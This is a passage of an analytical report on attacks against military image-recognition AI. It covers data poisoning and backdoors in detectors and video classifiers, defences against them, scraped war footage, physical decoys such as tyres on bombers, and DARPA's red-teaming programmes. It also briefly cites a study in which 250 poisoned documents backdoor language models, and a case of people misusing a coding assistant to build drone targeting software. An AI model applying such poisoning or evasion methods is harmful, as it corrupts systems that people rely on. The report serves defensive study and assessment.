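To measure the effect of position, they moved the trigger across each test image in steps of 50 pixels and averaged the success rates. An older kind of trigger, always in the same corner during training, succeeded 94 per cent of the time in that corner but averaged only 21 per cent across the image, compared with 91 per cent for the mug trigger. These figures cover six kinds of attack, including mislabelling, hiding objects and creating false ones. The backdoor lowered mAP on clean images by about two percentage points on average.

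The attacker again had to control the training, and poisoned 30 per cent of the images to make the detector mislabel objects and 70 per cent to make it miss them. This matters to a defender who downloads a trained detector, as Liezenga and colleagues say military developers increasingly do because training one from scratch takes too long.

The results are weaker evidence about drones. The mug in the tests was digital, and in the main experiments it was 50 or 70 pixels wide in a 640-pixel image. In a drone image where each pixel covers 0.056 metres, a real mug would be less than two pixels wide, and an object would have to be 2.8 metres wide to span 50 pixels. In the team's preliminary tests, a trigger that the model had seen only at 50 pixels worked in 87 per cent of cases at that size but in fewer than 10 per cent when shrunk to 10 pixels. With a fixed lens, the trigger would shrink by that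 much if the drone moved five times as far away.

### Poisoned video with correct labels

Video classifiers can need far less poisoned data than detectors. Xie, Yan and Hong (2022), in *Stealthy 3D Poisoning Attack on Video Recognition Models*, report success rates of up to 95 per cent after poisoning less than about 0.5 per cent of the training data, without changing any labels.

In one test on the UCF101 action videos, the attack altered a fifth of the training videos in a single class, about 21 videos or 0.2 per cent of the training set. When the trigger was present, the classifiers mistook videos from another class for the altered class in 86 to 96 per cent of cases.

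The team altered the 21 videos by no more than 8 of 255 brightness steps, until the network's internal representations of them resembled those of videos from another class with the trigger added. A person would still label the activity correctly, but the classifier learned to associate that kind of representation with the label. The trigger was a faint, natural-looking texture in a small part of the frame, and people surveyed saw no difference in 97.5 per cent of the videos that contained it.

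Accuracy on clean videos fell by just over one percentage point. A standard outlier-detection method found only about 11 per cent of the poisoned videos, rising to 27 per cent after the team gave it examples of the same type of trigger.

The attacker had two large advantages. The defender took a public network and retrained only the last part, so the descriptions stayed as the attacker had calculated them. The attacker also knew the network's design and the training data. In the paper's example, the attack succeeded about 50 per cent of the time when the defender used a different network.

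The table sets these results beside the others. The success rates are not directly comparable, because each study defines success differently.

| Study | Task | Data poisoned | What the attacker controls | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bishoff and colleagues | Labelling pixels | 10% | Images, and labels except in the texture version | 89–94% |
| Liezenga and colleagues | Detecting vehicles | 20–40% | Images and labels | 5–52% |
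| Dunnett and colleagues | Hiding COCO objects | 50% | Images, labels and training | 97–98% |
| Liu and colleagues | Six attacks on a detector | 30–70% | Images, labels and training | 79–99.6% |
| Xie, Yan and Hong | Classifying video | About 0.2% | Images, with knowledge of the network | 86–96% |

Detectors are probably harder to poison than video classifiers because they propose many boxes for each object, and the backdoor has to change every box that would otherwise reveal the object, while a video classifier gives only one answer. The 21 videos are stronger evidence for RAND's advice to protect training data than RAND's own test with stand-in models, in which secrecy made little difference.

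### What each defence needs

The simplest remedy for a suspected backdoor is to train the detector further on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues tried this with 50 and 100 clean traffic-sign images, and in most cases the BadDet+ attack still hid more than 40 per cent of the signs. Larger sets might work better, but the defender would first have to check that the images were clean.

Three methods from 2026 take other approaches. SAGE, by Han and colleagues, removes suspicious images before training. DistScan (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift*) checks a trained detector for backdoors. The method in *ODPure* (Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) cleans each image before analysis and leaves the detector unchanged.

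| Method | What the defender needs | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | The training set, with a few images confirmed as clean and a few as poisoned | Attack success falls from 90–94% to 13–46% | Tests used small-image classifiers |
| DistScan | The detector's raw predictions, some clean images and the class counts of the training data | 97% of detectors classified correctly | Tests covered only triggers that affect the whole scene |
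| ODPure | Permission to run pictures through the detector | Attack success falls to 0–28% | Heavy processing, and weaker against some triggers |

SAGE needs very few confirmed examples. Han and colleagues note that many earlier methods need between 100 and 10,000 images known to be clean, and that a single poisoned image among 100 can make one of them worse than guessing. By default, SAGE uses 20 clean images and 2 poisoned ones. It compares every other training image with these 22 and calculates a score:

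score = Σ w·g / Σ w

Here g is 1 for a confirmed poisoned example and 0 for a clean one, and the weight w rises steeply with similarity. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. With 2 poisoned and 20 clean examples, removal requires the average weight of the poisoned ones to be at least ten times that of the clean ones. An image that resembles all 22 equally scores 0.09 and stays in the set.

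SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images when the poisoning used no trigger, and it discarded no more than 2 per cent of the training set. FLARE, a competing method, suppressed all four tested backdoors more strongly than SAGE did, but the resulting classifiers were right only 46 to 55 per cent of the time. SAGE mistakenly removed about 200 clean images when the team chose two clean examples from each class, compared with 1,500 to 2,200 when the team chose the examples at random.

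Finding the first two poisoned images is the hard part. A defender might get them by investigating a suspicious failure, so SAGE is most useful after the defender has discovered an attack and wants to know how much of the archive it affects.

DistScan checks a detector for backdoors without needing a known attack. A detector first produces many candidate boxes and then discards the overlapping ones. DistScan counts the candidates in each class on clean images and compares each class's share with its share of the training data. If cars make up half the labelled objects but a much smaller share of the candidates, the detector may have a backdoor. The comparison works without the trigger because poisoned training can change how often the detector predicts each class, even on clean images.

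This method classified 288 detectors as backdoored or clean with 97 per cent accuracy. The figure is somewhat inflated because the main test used the threshold that worked best on those same detectors. The team also kept only backdoors that cut mAP from above 60 per cent to below 5 per cent when the trigger appeared, so the result is weak evidence that the method would detect a backdoor that hides one type of vehicle. If the defender bought the detector, the class counts may come from the supplier under suspicion.

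ODPure needs the least information. It makes 45 copies of each picture by applying 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each. A diffusion model repairs the copies, and the detector analyses all of them. ODPure keeps an object only if the detector draws similar boxes in enough copies. Zeng and colleagues found that the detector usually still finds real objects, while a trigger takes effect in some copies but not others.

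The defence eliminated false objects in the main tests and reduced mislabelling to between 1.5 and 17.4 per cent. It worked less well against attacks that made objects disappear, the error an analyst is least likely to catch, and 19 to 28 per cent of these still succeeded. When the trigger looked like a real object, up to 46 per cent of mislabelling attacks still succeeded. Plain single-colour triggers were even harder to remove, which is a concern for overhead images because a plain surface is the easiest trigger to make large enough.

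Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed, but the method needs a lot of computation. At 30 frames a second, making 45 copies of each frame would require 1,350 repairs and 1,350 detector runs every second. That rules out most live video, although a defender could use the method on stored images or on a single frame that an important decision depends on.

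## Public combat footage used as training data

Experiments on backdoors usually begin with the altered images already in the training set. In wartime, an opponent may be able to put them there by posting altered video online and waiting for someone to collect it as training data.

Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* documents a team, probably freelancers in Russia, that used the company's Claude coding tool from mid-May to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The team trained an image classifier on scraped Ukrainian combat footage, divided the targets into "enemy" and "friendly", and put Russian systems on an allow-list, presumably so that the drones would spare them. The software could choose a target, including a person, and order the detonation without human approval.

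The case documents the use of scraped footage but is not evidence of a poisoning attack. Anthropic does not report any tampering with the videos or say where the team found them. CNA's *Russian team 'misused' Claude AI to train a killer drone*, a commentary by the researcher John Heckman, suggests soldiers' Telegram channels, compilations of drone strikes, and the archives of journalists and open-source researchers as possible sources. "Ukrainian" could mean that Ukrainians filmed the footage or only that it was filmed in Ukraine.

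Anthropic judges that the team was not a Russian state entity and could not verify its claims of government funding, so the case is little evidence of how the Russian military builds its own training sets. The team had tested its software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. If Ukrainian units filmed any of the footage, the Russian classifier, which is the friendly one in this case and was meant for use against Ukraine, was trained at least partly on images whose content and captions Ukrainians controlled.

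### From a posted video to a trained model

A vehicle's shape doesn't reliably show which side it belongs to in this war, because both armies use Soviet-designed vehicles such as the T-72 tank and the BMP-2. Labellers have to rely on painted markings, the caption or the identity of whoever posted the video, and an opponent controls all of these in its own footage. A labeller who trusts a false caption will mislabel the footage even if the images are unaltered.

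| Stage | What an outsider can influence | What a check can catch | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Events on camera, editing, place of posting | Copies, and files that changed after posting | A staged scene in an untouched file |
| Selection | Picture quality, captions that match search terms | One source supplying an unusual share of a class | Small contributions from many accounts |
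| Labelling | Captions, markings, stated place and date | Disagreement between labellers who work with and without the caption | Faint alterations, and markings that mislead everyone |
| Training | The starting model, if the outsider supplies it | A loss of accuracy on the developer's own footage | A backdoor whose trigger is missing from the test |
| Deployment | The scene in front of the camera | Disagreement with another sensor | Errors that the other sensor shares |

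The developer's own footage matters at the training stage because a test set taken from the same scrape as the training data can contain the same false captions and markings. The model would then score well by repeating those errors.

### Bought datasets and downloaded models

A developer who buys footage inherits the collector's choices, and the collections are far too large to inspect in full. According to CNA, Ukraine's drone video system OCHI has gathered well over 2 million hours of footage since 2022. The US company Enabled Intelligence says it has packaged more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone video into a commercial dataset for training military AI. An outsider should find it harder to add files to a state's own archive than to a public channel, but an opponent can still stage scenes for the state's drones to film.

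At 2,000 working hours a year, one person would need 250 years to watch half a million hours of video. A random sample of 1 per cent would take two and a half years. If an opponent had planted 100 clips, the chance that at least one was in the sample would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The reviewer would also have to recognise it. In the experiment that Han and colleagues cite, annotators missed more than 86 per cent of subtly altered pictures with unchanged labels. If reviewers of video did equally badly, the chance of finding even one planted clip would be:

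1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.14)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

It is very uncertain how much poisoned footage an opponent would need. Liezenga and colleagues poisoned 20 to 40 per cent of a set of vehicle pictures with poor results, and 30 per cent of half a million hours of footage would be 150,000 hours. The video attack by Xie, Yan and Hong poisoned about 0.2 per cent, which would be 1,000 hours. According to ExecutiveGov, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models whatever their size. If 250 one-minute clips were enough for a video model, the opponent would need about four hours of footage. The number still needs to be measured for video models, because that study used text and tested only a trigger word that made the model produce gibberish.

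INSS, an Israeli security think tank, counts pretrained models and upstream repositories as entry points alongside training datasets, and notes that the eventual user may never see the manipulated material. A developer who downloads a detector usually cannot inspect the images it was trained on, and checking the new footage used for fine-tuning will not reveal a backdoor from the earlier training. If two suppliers start from the same dataset or model, comparing their detectors may not help, because both may have learned the same fault.

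Anthropic also describes an espionage operation, consistent with public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, that stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system. The intruders spent several days reverse-engineering the system and worked out its architecture and which suppliers it depends on. Anthropic reports no attempt to alter the product, but the stolen information would help with both evasion and poisoning, since it could show an opponent which model to attack and which companies contribute to it.

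### Poisoned, staged and accidentally misleading footage

Footage can mislead a model even if nobody intended to attack one. *Poisoned Wells Before The War*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point, reserves the term "data poisoning" for deliberate manipulation. The institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* argues that false labels and clean-label attacks could compromise American surveillance classifiers, not that they have. A July 2026 opinion article in Breaking Defense says it is unclear whether the Pentagon has already encountered poisoning in its own systems.

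Staged footage, by contrast, is well documented, although its makers meant it for human viewers. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine* reports that since at least September 2025, Russian soldiers have been infiltrating areas and conspicuously raising flags to mislead analysts who map the front line from public video. Russian sources have since begun using AI to insert soldiers with flags into videos of places that no soldiers had reached. The institute observed at least 35 suspected cases between June and August 2026, and commercial detection software rated at least 10 of them as altered with high confidence. The sources mix these clips with authentic ones in the same montage, so a developer who approves or rejects whole videos could easily approve some of the altered clips.

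How much misleading footage harms a classifier depends on how the footage is labelled. A clip of a real soldier holding a flag in a village his side doesn't control is still a good example for training a model to recognise soldiers, but a bad one for training it to recognise Russian-held positions. A soldier inserted by AI is less reliable for both purposes, because the model may learn traces of the image generator instead of how soldiers look through a drone's camera.

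An opponent could also teach a false association using genuine video and correct labels. Suppose it paints a mark on 95 per cent of its vehicles in the videos it publishes, while 1 per cent of the defender's vehicles have something similar. If the training set contains equal numbers from each side, the share of unmarked vehicles that belong to the opponent is:

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99) ≈ 0.048

A model that relied only on the mark would give an unmarked enemy vehicle a score of about 5 per cent for "enemy". The opponent could then avoid identification by leaving the paint off in battle. Real models also use other cues, which would weaken the effect, but few of them may be useful when both armies drive the same vehicles. A developer can test for this reliance by masking the markings in labelled pictures and measuring how far accuracy falls.

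Evasion patterns can enter the training data by accident when someone films a vehicle that carries one and a developer later scrapes the video. If the images are labeled correctly, they may make the model harder to fool with such patterns. The closest evidence comes from tests in which researchers added such examples on purpose. Wang and colleagues' ARMOR training protected a detector against printed patches better than ordinary fine-tuning did, and retraining in the RAND radar test recovered nearly all the performance lost to simulated reflectors.

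The teams in both experiments knew where the vehicles were. If a developer instead labels scraped video with an existing detector, the detector may miss vehicles that the patterns hide and leave them unlabeled, which would harm retraining in the same way as any other suppressed detection. Even correct labels can cause problems if only one kind of vehicle carries the pattern, because the model may learn to associate the pattern with that vehicle. Neither experiment tested patterns that entered the training data by accident, so the benefit of scraped examples remains a reasonable guess.

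### Systems that mix secret and public sources

Public footage can also influence a military decision without being used to train a model. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the US think tank IAPS, describes tools that process large volumes of data and generate recommendations for military decision-makers. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn that such systems make data a target in war. The excerpt reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire explains that these systems generally work better with more data, which encourages armed forces to add commercial and open-source material to their own intelligence. Each added source gives an enemy another place to insert false information.

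Their example is a Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded in the Middle East in spring 2026. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retell CNN's account, which relies on four anonymous sources, so neither article independently confirms it.

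In Ynet's retelling, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components linked to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and circulated it. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the error. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

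Bresnick and Probasco use the incident to illustrate the risk of combining sources, but CNN's account, as retold, attributes the error to the chatbot and does not mention hostile data. The incident is better evidence of how an error can spread when sources are combined. Once the finding was in the usual format, readers had less reason to ask which parts came from intercepts, the internet or the chatbot.

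Outdated data caused a US strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in late February, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the Los Angeles Times. The strike killed an estimated 120 children. The US had previously classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database. A training archive could fail in the same way, though the Minab case did not involve poisoning. If someone exposes a video as staged, the correction helps only if it reaches every dataset and model that used the video.

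Combining sources can also make one false video look like several pieces of evidence. Suppose a detector trained on a channel's footage marks a launcher in a new video from the same channel, and a language model extracts "launcher" from the caption. The system may record two agreeing sources, although the same people supplied the training footage, the new video and the caption.

### What provenance records can establish

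In 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its domestic and international partners issued guidance on protecting the data behind AI systems. ExecutiveGov reports that the guidance recommends running quality controls and verifying where data comes from when collecting it.

A provenance record lists a file's source, collection date and every later change. To check a file's integrity, the developer calculates its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compares it with an earlier hash. This reveals whether a supplier or intruder swapped the file after approval. The check is especially useful for datasets of web links, because a page's owner can replace the video behind a link at any time. A digital signature also identifies the holder of the key that signed the file, as it does for live drone video. Scraped video will often lack a valid signature,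 since many sharing sites recompress what users upload.

A valid signature shows who supplied a file but not whether the scene was staged, because an opponent can also sign staged footage. Likewise, a hash calculated at collection confirms only that the video has not changed since then.

Checking the scene requires evidence from outside the file. Researchers often geolocate a video by matching its landmarks with maps and satellite images. According to CNA, the Eyes on Russia map project has verified and mapped more than 30,000 incidents. Geolocation is not enough for the Russian flag videos, because it gives the right location both when soldiers really infiltrate a village to raise a flag and when AI inserts them into genuine footage of the village. A separate recording of the same moment could expose the inserted soldiers, and later satellite or drone images might show that the real ones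 did not stay.

Provenance records become more useful once somebody has found a problem in the data. A developer who knows which videos came from a discredited channel can remove them and retrain, then compare the old and new models on footage from its own drones. Without those records, the developer has to search for similar pictures or discard the whole archive.

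## Decoys in war and official assessments

Russian forces may have laid car tyres on their bombers to deceive software, unlike their flag videos, which they staged for human viewers. On 28 August 2023 a Maxar satellite photographed a Tu-95 with tyres on its wings and fuselage at Engels-2, an air base in southwestern Russia that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* also shows tyres on Tu-160 bombers and a Su-34 combat jet. The practice continued for at least a year. In October 2024 DroneXL (2024), citing The Barents Observer, reported up to 20 tyres on each wing of Tu-95s at Olenya, a base inside the Arctic Circle.

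### Why put tyres on a bomber?

According to Business Insider, some observers thought the tyres were shields against drones, while others thought they were meant to confuse weapons that recognise targets by their appearance. As shields, twenty tyres, each a metre across, would cover only about 16 square metres, or roughly a tenth of a Tu-95's wing, but they could still protect a few vulnerable places, such as fuel tanks.

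The Aviationist's *Some Of The Russian Tu-95s Covered With Car Tires Miss Engines* (2023) reports that satellite images showed tire-covered bombers without engines or propellers. These aircraft might have been awaiting repair or serving as bait, and may not have been worth much protection.

The War Zone favours the recognition theory, partly because of the timing. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, and in 2023 it reportedly began using a version of its own Neptune missile against land targets. At the end of the flight, all three find the target by comparing images from an infrared camera with stored images. Radio jamming does not affect this kind of guidance, so the defender has to change what the camera records.

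In 2024 Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the theory some official support when she said that if someone puts tyres on a plane's wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". In the remarks quoted by The War Zone, she described an effect on software and did not say why Russia used tyres, although the headline presents them as confirmation of Russia's purpose. Business Insider reports more cautiously that the tactic can confuse weapons.

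Moore's quoted remarks also include no detection rates. The closest measurements are of cars, where Woo and Lee's random roof patterns had a large effect and Shrestha and colleagues' ordinary markings had very little. The effect of tyres on a bomber could be anywhere in that range, and a missile's infrared seeker may respond differently from a detector that analyses satellite pictures.

### Painted aircraft and other decoys

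Russia has also painted outlines of aircraft on the ground at air bases. A satellite image of Engels-2 shows painted Tu-95s beside a real one covered with tyres. At a naval base, someone painted the outline of a submarine and added a false sail, the tower on top of the hull.

Russia repainted warships of its Black Sea Fleet in 2023. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* describes large areas blacked out with paint made to suppress infrared, very probably to break up the ships' outlines and confuse Storm Shadow's image matching. As with the tyres, the purpose is inferred from the appearance and the timing.

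| Measure | Possible error | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Tyres on wings | Missed aircraft | A person looking at the picture |
| Aircraft painted on the ground | False aircraft | The lack of height and shadow |
| Submarine outline with a false sail | False submarine | A radar image, or a boat that never moves |
| Dark areas on a ship | Missed or mislabelled ship | Radar, which can still detect the whole hull |

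Ukraine has used physical decoys more than Russia has, according to The War Zone, though the outlet gives no count. The Ukrainian record is little help in judging how decoys affect classifiers without data on how often they drew fire and whether a person or a program chose the target. *The Future of Deception in War* (2025), which draws lessons from Ukraine, finds that existing US and NATO principles for planning deception are still useful.

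A convincing false target takes more work than a disguise. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, because advanced algorithms would immediately discount it. A decoy also has to imitate the signals and daily activity of a real aircraft, whereas someone hiding an aircraft only has to interfere with enough of the cues the detector uses.

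### Fooling a model without knowing it

Calculating an adversarial pattern requires access to the model or a stand-in for it, but laying tyres on an aircraft's wings does not. Soldiers who do this are assuming that the model's developers trained it on pictures of clean aircraft. A detector may have learned to recognise aircraft by their smooth, pale wings with unbroken edges, and dark tyres all over the wings make the image unlike its training examples.

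The disadvantage is that the soldiers cannot measure how well the tyres work. An attacker with a stand-in model can try thousands of patterns and keep the best, while the crew at Engels-2 might learn only whether a missile hit. They could test the tyres on their own detector, but the result might not hold for the enemy's.

Decoys also vary in how well they fool people. The Houthis' converted fishing boats deceived human observers, but journalists recognised the tyre-covered Tu-95s in commercial satellite pictures and noticed the missing engines. The tyres would therefore do little against an analyst who sees the picture, but they matter when software selects which pictures reach the analyst or when a missile selects its own target.

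Retraining is the obvious remedy, and Moore used the tyres to argue for doing it faster. She wanted military users to be able to label new pictures themselves and have the model retrained. If that takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day. A simple ratio gives the share of time for which the model is out of date:

out-of-date share = r / c

Here r is the number of days from the appearance of a new disguise until a retrained model is in use, and c is the number of days between new disguises. If the enemy changes the disguise every 360 days and retraining takes 180, the model is out of date half the time. Cutting r to 14 days reduces that to about 4 per cent. If r is longer than c, the model is always out of date.

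Zhang and colleagues draw a similar lesson from radar and radio in the Second World War, when the advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice when a device had been defeated and replace it. They doubt that an enemy would keep repainting a pattern the size of a football field if the defender could find it within days. Their reasoning does not apply to tyres, which a ground crew can rearrange in an afternoon.

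### Calculated patterns in wartime

The published accounts of the tyres, painted outlines and warships do not suggest that anyone calculated a pattern to fool a model. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, has a current programme on attacking military AI. The programme's page, *SABER*, describes adversarial attacks as not yet practically demonstrated in operational settings, and the programme's manager said the same in March 2025.

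That is good evidence that such attacks were not common knowledge among specialists, but weaker evidence that nobody had tried one. Tyres on a runway are visible in commercial satellite images, but a faint change to a video stream would not be. An army that had hidden a vehicle with a calculated pattern would also have reason to keep the pattern secret so that it could use it again. The public record is therefore likely to contain more crude decoys than subtle ones, regardless of which armies use more.

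### How serious is the threat?

Official and policy studies disagree about the risk, partly because they address different questions. In December 2022 Zhang and colleagues rated the risk from hiding attacks as lower than academic research implies. They reasoned that these attacks require too much knowledge and are hard to deliver, and that simpler methods often work better. They also failed to reproduce some published attacks, so they suspected that researchers had selected their best examples.

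The team tested simpler methods on software that identifies speakers by voice. It was right 82 per cent of the time on unaltered recordings. A calculated perturbation lowered that to 70 per cent, while static lowered it to 56 and a reduced sampling rate to 32. But the comparison favours the simpler methods, because the team had calculated the perturbation against a different program, one that transcribes speech. Against that program, they found that calculated perturbations could reach a success rate of 100 per cent.

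The tyres support RAND's argument that an enemy may not need calculated patterns, but not the conclusion that military recognition software is safe. Missing a bomber matters just as much whether tyres or a calculated pattern caused the error. RAND's judgement also leaves out false targets, such as the painted Tu-95s.

The printed roof patches that Wang and colleagues tested in August 2026 make the physical attack look somewhat stronger, though only at one site.

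JAPCC's *Adversarial Machine Learning*, from a NATO-accredited centre for air power, gives less weight to the attacker's difficulties, arguing that military opponents will have the time and ability to develop these attacks. Armies also want to send robots into the most dangerous areas, where the enemy has the most control over the surroundings. This is a fair objection to RAND's point about delivery when the camera is on a low-flying drone. The objection is weaker for a distant aircraft, because controlling the ground does not make a printed pattern easier to resolve.

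#### Attack or malfunction?

For the British foreign ministry, RAND Europe (2026) studied how adversarial attacks could affect relations between states. Using five scenarios, the researchers found that such attacks may give the attacker an advantage over the defender. They also found that states could misjudge each other because an attack is hard to trace and hard to tell from an ordinary malfunction. The danger is greatest where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, since an attack on one could accidentally affect the other.

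Misses caused by an attack are hard to separate from ordinary ones. Suppose spot checks find an average of 100 missed vehicles a month, and each miss is independent of the others. Chance alone would typically move the monthly count by about √100 = 10 in either direction, so an attack that added ten misses would look like a slightly bad month. Real misses cluster with weather and terrain, which makes the normal variation larger and the attack harder to find.

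This is consistent with the 2022 judgement, because a government can wrongly blame an enemy for a malfunction even if no attack would have worked, and the belief that its systems are vulnerable can weaken its credibility with allies. But scenarios cannot show how likely any of this is. RAND Europe recommends agreeing on red lines and channels of communication with rivals, investigating serious incidents, and keeping fallback systems.

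The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026), a study done with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, also warns that interference can be hard to tell from system failure. The study, which relied on interviews, a workshop and scenarios, considers people more vulnerable than the data, algorithms or computing hardware, because opponents can trick them and they may lose skills as they delegate tasks to machines. It recommends that NATO keep backup ways of passing information and rehearse using them.

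The Atlantic Council also concludes that military AI increases the consequences of existing cyber risks but creates no fundamentally new kind of vulnerability. Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said in 2024 that AI inherits the weaknesses of ordinary software but also has unique ones, such as susceptibility to patches that could make a model misidentify a tank as a school bus. Turek's distinction is more useful for a surveillance chain because better network security would help against stolen models and poisoned archives, but not against tyres and printed patterns, which reach the model through a camera that is working properly.

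### GARD: testing defences in public

DARPA has run two programmes on these weaknesses. It announced the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), in February 2019. DARPA (2019) criticised existing defences for protecting only against specific attacks chosen in advance, and sought broader ones.

In December 2021 the GARD programme published its tools, which DARPA (2021) describes. One of them, Armory, is a testbed that runs defences against known attacks under repeatable conditions. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that researchers had begun outside the programme. GARD also released APRICOT, a dataset for testing physical patches on object detectors, and a collection of defences known to be broken, so that researchers could practise finding faults.

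Researchers in this field often make the error of testing a defence only against attacks not designed to defeat it, and the broken defences address this. Bruce Draper, GARD's manager, compared the approach to cryptography, where public attempts to break a system have improved the technology.

GARD was due to end in fiscal 2024. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and that the budget request fell from $10 million for 2024 to nothing for 2025. Turek called the programme's defences state of the art. The article does not report which military systems use them or how well they work there.

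### SABER: attacking whole systems

DARPA launched Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) in March 2025 to build a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories where researchers controlled the data and had access to the model, so the results may not apply to operations.

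Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, identifies eight points where a military AI system could be attacked. Before training, an attacker could arrange the surroundings to poison future data, manipulate the sensors, corrupt their feed or alter the database. An attacker could also tamper with the model itself, degrade the data it receives in use, probe it for information, or put a trigger or patch in front of it. Bastian, the programme's manager, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model alone.

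The plan has two sets of exercises, each lasting nine months. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a small drone fail a reconnaissance or strike mission. Bastian scores the red team with this formula:

R = 1 / (θₚP + θₜT + θ꜀C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, on a common scale, and the θ weights add up to one. A lower P, T or C gives the red team a higher score. The programme requires a 20 per cent improvement by the third experiment in each set.

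A higher score does not necessarily mean a more damaging attack. With equal weights and P = 0.5, T = 0.6 and C = 0.4, R is 2. If the team cuts only C, to 0.15, R rises to 2.4, which meets the 20 per cent target even though the vehicle is no slower than before. For the drone, Bastian's slides define P as the failure rate divided by the success rate, so a stronger attack would lower the red team's score. The team would have to use the success rate under attack instead for the formula to make sense.

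DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team will have to consider several sensors at once and will work with different amounts of knowledge about the target. The team will also test poisoned data, though DARPA does not guarantee that the defending team will train on it. Testing under these conditions would fill several gaps in the published research. But the exercises concern vehicles and drones that act on what they themselves recognize, so they will not measure what happens when a headquarters combines many feeds and analysts work through a queue.

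BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract, according to *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026). In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. Results may take some time, since the drone exercises would end at about the start of 2028 if the 24-month schedule began around the time of these awards.

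### What outsiders cannot check

Even then, DARPA may not publish the findings. SABER is a Secret programme, participants in its exercises need security clearances, and researchers need DARPA's approval to publish. Outsiders also do not know whether the Pentagon has followed RAND's advice to measure attacks on its production models, or how quickly it retrained any model that failed to recognise an aircraft under tyres.

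Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of attacks that work on a drone in service would help an enemy more than GARD's general-purpose tools do. But it also prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests or pointing out a missing control, as they can with a published study of patches on cars. DARPA could reduce this problem without identifying any system by publishing how often plain decoys succeeded in the exercises compared with calculated patterns.
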